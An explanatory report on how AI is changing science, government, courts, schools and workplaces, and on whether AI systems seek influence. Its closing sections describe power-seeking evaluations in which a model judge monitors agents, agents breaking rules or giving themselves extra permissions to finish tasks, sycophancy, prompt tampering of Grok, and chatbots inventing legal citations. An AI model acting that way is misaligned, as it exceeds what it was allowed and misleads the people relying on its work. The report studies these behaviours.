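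arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't show that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The STOC conference may also have added to the total, because its call for papers required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference's 2 November deadline. Its 1,665 papers are nearly as many as the whole increase from September to October (1,789), though many authors would have posted theirs anyway or had done so earlier.

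The cap is also easy to get round. It applies to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Avasthi objects to the principle, arguing that if scientists using AI can get from a question to a result in days, the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. A defender could reply that a paper nobody has time to check adds little to science, though preprint servers have never promised much checking.

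Some institutions have tried to limit particular kinds of paper or author. SocArXiv, a social science preprint server, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, says the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy. This is a rare case of an institution excluding a topic because of a surge of papers. In May 2026, arXiv announced a ban on authors who submit AI content without checking it. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) welcomed the aim but doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce the ban on so many papers.

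STOC's committee changed more of its rules than most, and describes the changes as experiments.

| STOC 2027 rule | The committee's main reason |
|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | To leave time for proper discussion of each paper |
| Authors' names visible | Authors should stand behind their work |
| All submissions public | Authors should submit finished work, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
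| A video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper | To check that the authors understand their own result |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose it | AI can help with research, writing and checking |

STOC's committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and the conference's public list showed 1,665. A limit of five papers per author can do little to slow growth that comes from more authors, or from authors submitting three papers instead of one.

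Other conferences have also moved from banning AI towards regulating it. ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025 and introduced its two rules in 2026. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited authors from using AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if they disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

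Universities may also have to change how they hire. They have long treated a list of publications as evidence of ability, but that evidence is weaker if AI can help someone produce a paper in days. If hiring committees judged each candidate on a few works and tested how well the candidate understood them, young researchers would have less reason to use AI to write as many papers as possible.

### What science accepts as true or important

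The growth in papers and AI-assisted text is well established, but AI's exact share of that growth is uncertain. The rule changes are on public record, and institutions often cite AI as the reason for them. It is much less certain that AI has changed what scientists accept as true or important.

AI has clearly changed science in one sense, because it has produced discoveries. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the structures of proteins that scientists could previously determine only by slow laboratory work, and STOC's committee says AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems. But scientists can accept such results by their existing standards, since whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who or what found it.

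AI could also change the standards for judging papers, which would be a different kind of change. The closest evidence comes from ICLR, where AI reviews stress reproducibility and scalability more than human reviews do, and clarity less. But this may not affect which papers are accepted, because area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews, can discount comments they think unimportant. The nearly equal acceptance rates at ICML don't settle the question either, because a conference could accept the same share of papers while replacing clearly written ones with ones that are easier to reproduce.

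The STOC committee deliberately changed its standards in response to AI. Under its video instructions, reviewers may reject a paper solely because its authors explain it badly, without considering its technical merits. A correct and important theorem could be rejected because none of its authors can explain it. The rule counts as an effect of AI even though no AI system recommended it.

Conference records could better test whether AI reviews change what the field values. Some papers at ICLR got several AI reviews and others of similar quality got none, partly by chance. If AI reviews do change what the field values, the accepted papers that got several should be less clear but easier to reproduce than the accepted papers that got none. Researchers would have to allow for how conferences match reviewers to papers, since some subjects may attract more reviewers who use AI.

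## What AI has changed in government, courts, schools and workplaces

Few institutions keep records as complete as those of science, and many don't record whether anyone used AI. Researchers therefore know more about how often people in these institutions use AI than about whether it changes their decisions. It is even harder to tell whether a person or an AI system made a decision, because an official, judge or manager usually signs it in both cases.

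### Parliaments and government offices

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for AI-written passages in 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions in the Swedish parliament. They trained a classifier on texts from before 2021 and AI versions of the same texts, then ran it on later texts. The table shows the British results.

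| Year | Statements with at least one flagged paragraph | Statements flagged as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| 2026, to April | 15.5% | 2.1% |

The figures for 2021 measure the classifier's mistakes, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) reports that 243 of the British texts contained AI-assisted content, but about 95 of those would be false alarms if the classifier kept making mistakes at the 2021 rate. The jump in the last column probably comes from five or six statements. The Swedish evidence is stronger, because the share of motions flagged as a whole rose from almost zero to 6.5%. No text in either country disclosed any use of AI.

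The British texts that Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* calls motions are written statements. Most of these come from ministers, so civil servants may have drafted many of the flagged passages.

Speeches show a similar change. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* counted uses of "I rise to speak", a phrase the Labour MP Mike Reader considers a sign of ChatGPT. Members of both houses used it 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 times in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. The 2025 count is 2.6 times the 2023 count, which is a better baseline than 2024, when Parliament closed for several weeks for a general election. Some of the increase may come from the more than 300 new MPs elected in 2024, who might prefer a formal opening.

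The number of written questions MPs sent to government departments to get information doubled in 2025, leaving officials with far more to answer. The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that Commons clerks blamed AI. But none of the MPs in Sky News' *Number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year* said they used AI for their questions. Some said departments had failed to answer the first time, and some newly elected members said they were still learning the system. Nobody has shown that AI-written questions or speeches changed a vote or a law.

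AI also writes part of what governments publish and receive. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates from word frequencies that, in late 2024, AI helped write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and 18% of the text in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator.

Mistakes sometimes reveal that AI was used in an official report. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to Australia's employment department, after an academic noticed references to works that don't exist. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte and the department said the findings and recommendations still stood.

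Governments also use AI to read public comments. In 2025, the UK government's tool Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes. The government said officials who did the same work got nearly identical results. Comparing the two is a useful check, because an official who reads only a list of themes can't tell which comments it leaves out.

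### A fraud system that made the decision

Governments were using automated systems to judge benefit claims long before chatbots, and the effects of some of these systems are much better documented than those of chatbots. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. In many cases MiDAS also made the fraud finding itself. The agency could then demand the benefits back, add a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from people's wages.

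The agency later reviewed the findings it had made up to August 2015. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports the results.

| How the agency reached its finding of fraud | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

MiDAS therefore made about 34,000 false findings of fraud without employee involvement. The error rate was much lower when employees were involved, but the agency didn't assign cases at random, so the cases that reached employees may have been different. Nearly 10,000 of the findings that employees took part in were still wrong.

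MiDAS followed fixed rules, and a current AI model might assess the same files far more accurately. The system did so much damage partly because its findings took effect unless somebody stopped them. An agency that gave a better model the same authority would make fewer mistakes, but it would still be leaving the decision to software.

### Invented cases and new litigants

The best-known effect of AI on courts is the invented citation. In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a public database of such incidents. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases with invented material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 712 in late December 2025 (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Bloomberg Government,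 2025). Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

The problem may have passed its peak. Charlotin logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 from the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Recent figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions, but he attributes most of the decline to better models.

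Fewer invented cases doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to concede, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A judge can catch an invented case by looking it up, but an unnecessary concession looks like ordinary legal writing and may never be recorded in any database.

Invented citations usually waste time and money without deciding the case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they are right on the merits. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 but granted part of the lawyer's motion.

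AI may have a larger effect on who goes to court. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts. The table combines its main result with outcomes from the same research, as reported in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

| Cases brought by people without a lawyer | Before AI | Since AI |
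|---|---|---|
| Share of federal civil cases | 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Dismissed | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

People without lawyers filed 41,490 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, almost twice the earlier average, while the rates of different outcomes stayed nearly constant. If 23% of those cases end in a settlement, there will be about 9,500 settlements, roughly double the old number. AI appears to be helping some people who would once have stayed out of court get settlements, though most still lose.

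Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the increase, as Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out. A second study, *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in about 2.8 million filings after allowing for earlier trends, but it doesn't identify the cause either. But the details point towards AI. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, the growth is concentrated in cases that rely mostly on standard documents, such as consumer credit disputes, and absent from patent and securities law. The detector Pangram flagged one of 800 sampled complaints from before 2023 as AI-generated, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026.

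The most direct evidence comes from Vermont, where the federal court used to receive about 45 cases a year from people without lawyers and received more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. In nearly all the new cases, applicants asked the court to make the immigration service process a delayed application. Online guides had recommended drafting the complaint with Microsoft's Copilot and filing it in Vermont, where the court had a reputation for speed.

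Much of the extra work falls on the courts. By 2025, the number of documents and orders in the first 180 days of cases brought by people without lawyers had risen 158% above the earlier average. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

AI-drafted complaints also seem to do worse than others. Judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI text and 53.6% of those without, according to another researcher cited by MLex. This may be because AI let people with weaker cases file complaints, rather than because it made the complaints themselves worse.

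### Judges' own use

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of these, 22.4% used AI at work at least weekly and 38.4% never did. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Two judges said they used AI to make decisions, five to inform their decisions, and two to draft documents for the case record.

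Actual use of AI is probably higher than these answers indicate. Fifteen judges said they didn't use AI in their work, although they had answered another question by naming AI tools they used. Several didn't know what their staff did with AI. About 40% reported that their staff used it for research. One judge wrote that a clerk had tested an AI tool on a legal question and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Judges who avoid AI may also have been either more or less willing than others to answer the survey.

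AI legal research deserves more attention than AI drafting, because a tool that finds precedents can influence a ruling even when the judge writes all of it. If the tool returns six cases but misses the one that favours the defendant, the judge may reason carefully from an incomplete list, and nobody reading the ruling could see the tool's effect.

US courts have mostly responded to AI with advice. Under guidance from July 2025, federal judges should not delegate core judicial functions to AI and should check anything it produces, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The judiciary described this guidance in a letter to a senator after two judges admitted that AI had helped prepare court documents containing errors. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that an attempt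 to write formal AI rules is close to being shelved, partly because officials struggle to define AI.

Three federal appeals courts use AI for clerical work, checking tens of thousands of filings against formal requirements, and one of them also uses it to transcribe handwritten appeals. Courts in Shenzhen, China, have a language model that covers 85 steps in handling almost all civil and commercial cases, according to *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The paper lists unclear responsibility among the concerns.

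Models can already decide some cases competently. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a popular model the materials from an earlier experiment with human judges, and the model followed precedent more closely than the judges had. Law students in the original research had followed it about as closely as the model did. Whether that makes the model a better judge depends on how free judges should be to depart from precedent that seems unfair.

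### Newsrooms

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used the detector Pangram to check 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher shares in small local papers and on subjects such as weather. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. The researchers read 100 flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI.

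The opinion pieces matter out of proportion to their number. AI probably doesn't change the forecast when it writes a weather report, but it may change the argument when it helps a senator write a column. The study measured who wrote the words, so it can't show whether AI changed which stories editors chose or what readers believed.

### Hiring and lending

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), an article proposing how to govern AI, says that AI systems screen job applicants and decide loans "with minimal human intermediation". It gives no figures for how often people overrule these systems. Without such figures, the widespread use of screening tools doesn't show that the tools make the decisions.

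There is better evidence that screening affects which applicants get through. In the pymetrics records, one vendor's models rejected the same people more often than independent decisions would have. Language models may also favour applicants whose writing resembles their output. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants whose CVs came from the model that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The simulation doesn't show how many real employers screen this way, or whether a recruiter would have changed the shortlist.

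Recruiters may overrule AI recommendations less often than employers expect. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured one racial group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. With no recommendations, or neutral ones, they chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. The participants weren't choosing their own colleagues, and a manager who was might take more care.

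People who overrule a system sometimes make worse decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs, and found that new employees stayed about 15% longer after the change. Managers who more often passed over the test's preferred applicants hired people who left sooner, so by this measure their independent judgment led to worse decisions.

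The German company Schufa calculates credit scores and sells them to banks, which decide whether to grant each loan. In 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which, according to the German court that referred it, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that when a lender relies so heavily on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law, even if the lender formally makes the final decision.

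### Schools

Teachers adopted AI quickly. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 60% of US public school teachers said they had used it for work during the previous school year, and about a third used it every week. The effects on what students learn have been mixed.

The clearest institutional change is in rules on AI use. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A district can block a chatbot on its own computers, but it has little control over what students do at home. The bans will therefore affect homework much less than classwork, unless teachers move more graded work into supervised lessons.

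Some students will graduate from schools that restrict AI into jobs that expect them to use it. The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, now bars AI for most coursework. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. Both approaches can make sense, because firms need finished documents, while schools are trying to teach students to write those documents themselves.

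### Workplaces

Figures for AI in US workplaces range from very high to quite low, partly because they count different things.

| Measure, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | about 25% |
| Computing and publishing firms that use AI | more than 60% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

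The first two figures come from the Census Bureau, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the next two from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). The last is from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, which found no change from its previous survey. The share of employees who use AI can be more than half even though only a quarter of businesses use it, because large companies employ so many people and employees may use a chatbot without their employer knowing.

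Employees can use AI every day without noticeably raising their company's profit. Suppose 16% of a company's employees use AI daily and each saves three hours in a 40-hour week. The company saves 1.2% of its working time (0.16 × 3 ÷ 40). If those employees spend the time checking AI's work or answering more email, profit won't change. If they do more useful work, the gain could still be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales and costs, or competition could force the company to pass it on to customers as lower prices.

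This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations change more slowly than technology. A company gets a large benefit from AI only after reorganising jobs, approvals and software around it. The flat 37% figure suggests that few more companies have done this.

But profit is a poor measure of influence. A manager who lets a chatbot draft every performance review might alter several people's careers without affecting the company's profits. The 37% is evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed most businesses, but it doesn't measure how many decisions inside them would have gone differently without AI.

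### What a signature can't show

Reader, the Labour MP, defends using ChatGPT for constituents' problems so long as "a human always has the final say on what goes out the door". Many institutions rely on the same safeguard. A signature establishes who is responsible if something goes wrong, but not who made the decision, because a person can sign a document without reading it.

In a recent English assault case, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The officer asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to achieve the highest sentence. Courts read such statements as the victim's or family's own account of the harm. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but dismissed the offender's attempt to challenge the four-year sentence.

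The most useful single record is the override rate:

override rate = recommendations the reviewer rejected ÷ recommendations the reviewer saw

A low override rate can mean that reviewers approve everything or that the system is nearly always right. An independent check of the system's accuracy helps show which is true. Suppose 10% of a benefits system's recommended refusals are wrong, and reviewers overrule 1% of its refusals. Even if every reversal was correct, the reviewers caught only a tenth of the mistakes. If only 1% of the refusals were wrong, the same override rate could mean that the reviewers caught every mistake.

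The time a reviewer spends on a case is sometimes enough to show that they didn't read it, without any check of whether the decision was accurate. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a file can be open without anyone reading it.

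Saved drafts are most useful for written decisions, because even an AI grammar check can change a text's meaning. If an office keeps only the final letter, nobody can tell whether the official or the model added the sentence refusing the claim. The official's first draft, the instructions to the model and the model's reply would usually show where it came from.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
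| Override rate for each reviewer and kind of case | Whether reviewers ever depart from the system's advice |
| Time between recommendation and approval | Whether the reviewer could have read the file |
| Drafts and instructions to the model | Who introduced the conclusion |
| Reviewer's own view, noted before seeing the advice | Whether the advice changed it |

The last record comes closest to measuring influence, because it shows what the reviewer would have done without the system. An agency could collect it for a random sample of cases at little cost. If reviewers would refuse 30% of claims unaided but refuse 45% after seeing the system's advice, the advice changes at least 15 decisions in every 100. The agency would then have to find out which of those changes were improvements.

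Some governments already publish part of the information outsiders would need. The UK's official record for DSIT's *Parlex*, an AI tool that searches parliamentary history for policy staff, describes the tool's expected benefits and how staff did the work before. A similar record for a tool that recommends refusing a benefit or investigating a family could include how often staff override its recommendations, how long they typically spend reviewing them, and the results of a sample of cases decided without the tool.

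## Whether AI systems seek influence or only carry it

When an official signs a decision that software recommended, it can be hard to tell which of them made it, but few people would say the software wanted that result. People do say this about chatbots and agents, which hold conversations, carry out tasks and sometimes describe wishes of their own. The right remedy depends on whether a system seeks influence or only carries it. If a campaign has slanted the websites a chatbot reads, better sources would fix the problem, but they might not be enough if the chatbot were pursuing an aim of its own, because it might find another way to reach it.

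### Three views of what AI is

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these condense what many people know into a form that others can use. A price sums up many facts about supply and demand in one number, and a model does something similar with its training text. On this view, the model carries influence from some people to others, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

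In a March 2025 paper, Farrell and his co-authors reserve the word "agent" for something that can act on a changing world, revise its picture of that world and form new goals. They allow that future systems might qualify. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay by Farrell and Shalizi, calls it "a category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Today's AI agents already act, check the results and change their plans, so they meet more of the 2025 definition than earlier systems did. The dispute is now mainly about whether they form new goals.

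Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They count a system as an actor because it makes important decisions, coordinates activity on a large scale and affects what people want and can choose, and they don't claim that it is conscious or a person. They argue that laws designed for products or online platforms focus on harm to particular individuals and so miss shifts in power.

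Both papers compare AI with large institutions but reach opposite conclusions. Farrell and colleagues think people treat markets and states as agents because large systems are hard to think about otherwise. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply, in effect, that the position and effects of states and companies, rather than any human qualities, give policymakers good reason to treat them as actors. Much of this disagreement is about which description is more useful, which no experiment on a model could settle.

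The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a third approach, which he called the intentional stance. The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett held that if such predictions work reliably, the system really does have beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it. This makes claims about a system's aims testable, but it can also make it too easy to attribute aims. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but this predicts nothing more than saying that it turns on the heating below 20 degrees. Attributing aims to a system is most useful when it predicts behaviour in new situations better than a simpler description does.

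### Four claims that need different evidence

The claim that AI "influences" people can mean several things, some much harder to prove than others. The table illustrates them with a hypothetical chatbot that discusses a rent control measure with voters.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system has effects | Some users vote differently | A comparison with similar people who didn't use it |
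| It leans in a consistent direction | It favours "no" with most users | The same lean across many users, wordings and occasions |
| It adjusts its behaviour to reach a result | When the argument about cost fails, it tries one about housing supply | Researchers block one route, and it finds another to the same result |
| It seeks influence nobody gave it the task of seeking | It does all this without any instruction to oppose the measure | The same adjustment in several settings, after ruling out the prompt, the operator and the user as the source |

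The persuasion experiments provide good evidence that chatbots can influence people, and some evidence that they adjust their approach, since they answered each person's objections. But researchers had told the chatbots to persuade, so the experiments don't show whether AI systems seek influence without being told to. That is hard to test because training can produce tendencies nobody asked for, such as sycophancy. A model that consistently flatters people isn't necessarily seeking their approval. To show that it is, researchers would have to find that it changes tactics when flattery stops working.

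### Grok and South Africa

For a few hours in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Velez and colleagues report that it did the same in a conversation about sinus treatments.

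xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Grok itself told a user that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, as SpaceDaily reports. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because it may just be a plausible guess. In this case xAI confirmed that there had been an instruction, but denied having approved it.

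Grok's answers about South Africa consistently leaned in a direction that a person had chosen, and Grok showed little sign of adjusting to the conversation. A system trying to persuade people would probably have waited for a conversation about farming or African politics, but Grok brought up South Africa with baseball fans. An instruction to mention South Africa explains this better than a desire to make people believe the claims. The reports don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

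### Candidates who try to change the answers

People outside AI companies can also affect what chatbots say. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom to support, a chatbot first recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd also wanted to help small businesses, so he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website. The chatbot then changed its answer in his favour.

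Such changes can work quickly because chatbots now search the web for recent information. Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots' political answers, found that new text on Wikipedia reached one chatbot in about 12 minutes.

Consultants offer to do this on a larger scale. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report, describes a pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. The consultants proposed creating hundreds of policy pages, paying for placements on websites that chatbots often cite, and altering the content until chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. It is unclear whether his campaign, which didn't respond to Reuters, accepted the offer.

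Under this plan, the consultants would check the chatbots' answers, change their material and check again, while the chatbots summarised whatever they found. This is close to what Farrell and colleagues describe, where people influence other people through a model. A voter who saw only the answer might not realise that a campaign was behind it.

People in the field disagree about how well these methods work. Jordan Haines, whose organisation built the tool Lloyd used, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told the Times that models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process easily. Lloyd's experience doesn't settle this, because it is one before-and-after comparison and chatbots can give different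 answers to the same question. Caucus AI found that three chatbots repeated "Fish. Family. Freedom.", the slogan of Alaska Senate candidate Mary Peltola, but couldn't explain why that slogan had caught on.

### Tests with and without an assigned aim

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without further human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the company's newest models at the time refused nearly every task. Anthropic also tested models without safeguards to measure their raw ability. Two of these, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction in practice.

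In a later test, Anthropic found that a version of Claude Opus 5 trained only to be helpful was well below the level needed to run such a campaign alone. Anthropic had updated the test by then, so the two results don't show that models became less capable.

These tests measure whether a model can and will carry out somebody else's campaign. A model that did well might be very good at getting round obstacles, but its aim would still come from the person who set the task. The aim is also assigned in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), which simulates 40 ordinary agents and ten instructed to promote a political candidate. If the ten coordinate in ways nobody specified, they have found their own means of pursuing a goal the researchers chose.

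Other researchers have looked for aims that nobody assigned. In *SysAdmin* (2026), models worked with access to a computer system while another model judged whether they were seeking power. The judge flagged 1.82% of tasks. Some of those flags are probably false alarms, since the figure isn't corrected for the judge's mistakes. The researchers count 40 cases as genuine, but conclude that current models don't seek power to any substantial degree in this setting.

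*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether agents would break a rule when doing so helped them complete a task, and found that they seldom did. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful had a greater effect than raising the stakes of the task, which is some evidence that the agents adjusted their behaviour to what would work. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Even a clear case of rule-breaking would not show that a model seeks influence over people, because an agent that gives itself extra permissions to finish a repair may only be trying to finish the repair.

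### A social network for AI agents

Some of the most dramatic claims that AI systems have their own aims were about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to be debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

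Humans turned out to be heavily involved. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists also found that people could post directly as any agent. To estimate how many agents were acting alone, Li used the timing of their posts. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. Li measured how irregular each agent's posts were:

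coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give a value of 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.1. Li applied this measure to the 9,838 agents with at least five posts.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
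| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention, including consciousness and the new religion, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. One was the agents' habit of writing about "my human", which the site's own instructions had encouraged.

Timing is an indirect measure, however. Li checked it against promotional content and the characteristics of the agents' owners, and neither matched it. The main support for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li writes in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that autonomous ones did. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a peak in activity during North American and European business hours as separate evidence of human involvement.

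*Best Of Moltbook* points out that too many comments appeared on the site too quickly for people to have written them all. But a person could tell an agent to start a religion and leave it to write the scripture. Even perfectly regular posting wouldn't show that the religion was the agent's own idea, because the owner might have put the idea in the agent's settings.

How agents responded to each other is better evidence of their aims. An agent that sought influence should learn which posts win votes and write more like them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback barely changed what agents posted, and that no agent kept a leading position for long. This counts against the idea that most of these agents were competing for influence.

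Moltbook could still affect future models if developers train them on its posts. Brach and colleagues trained a model on the posts, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 37% to 19%. Training it on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21%, so most of the drop probably wasn't due to anything specific to AI agents. The researchers call the site more of a "harmless slopocalypse" than a disaster, though they don't rule out rarer risks.

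### Personas that spread between users

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas that seem to spread from one user to another. Lopez searched Reddit by hand and found people who believed they had "awakened" a being in their chatbot, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. From April 2025, many of them posted the being's manifestos about spirals, consciousness and AI rights, and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas for other people. Lopez thinks most of this spread without a deliberate plan, but takes seriously the possibility that some personas were acting strategically.

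The essay collects striking cases but doesn't estimate how common they are. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with one of the shared prompts, so the persona appeared because someone had asked for it. One reader objected that Lopez's comparison with parasites ignores what users believe, because posting on behalf of a being they think is conscious and needs their help is altruism, even if misguided. Lopez replied that users' good motives don't show that the persona is good for them.

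*Persona Parasitology* argues that what spreads is the pattern of text behind a persona, so the persona's apparent intentions are a poor guide to how the pattern behaves. If a few of a thousand chatbot manifestos happened to ask readers to pass them on, those few would be copied more, and after several rounds most of the manifestos in circulation would contain the request. This would look like a strategy, although no persona had planned it. The essay predicts that distinct types of persona should have emerged by late 2026, each suited to a different way of spreading. If personas all still looked alike by then, that would be evidence against strong selection.

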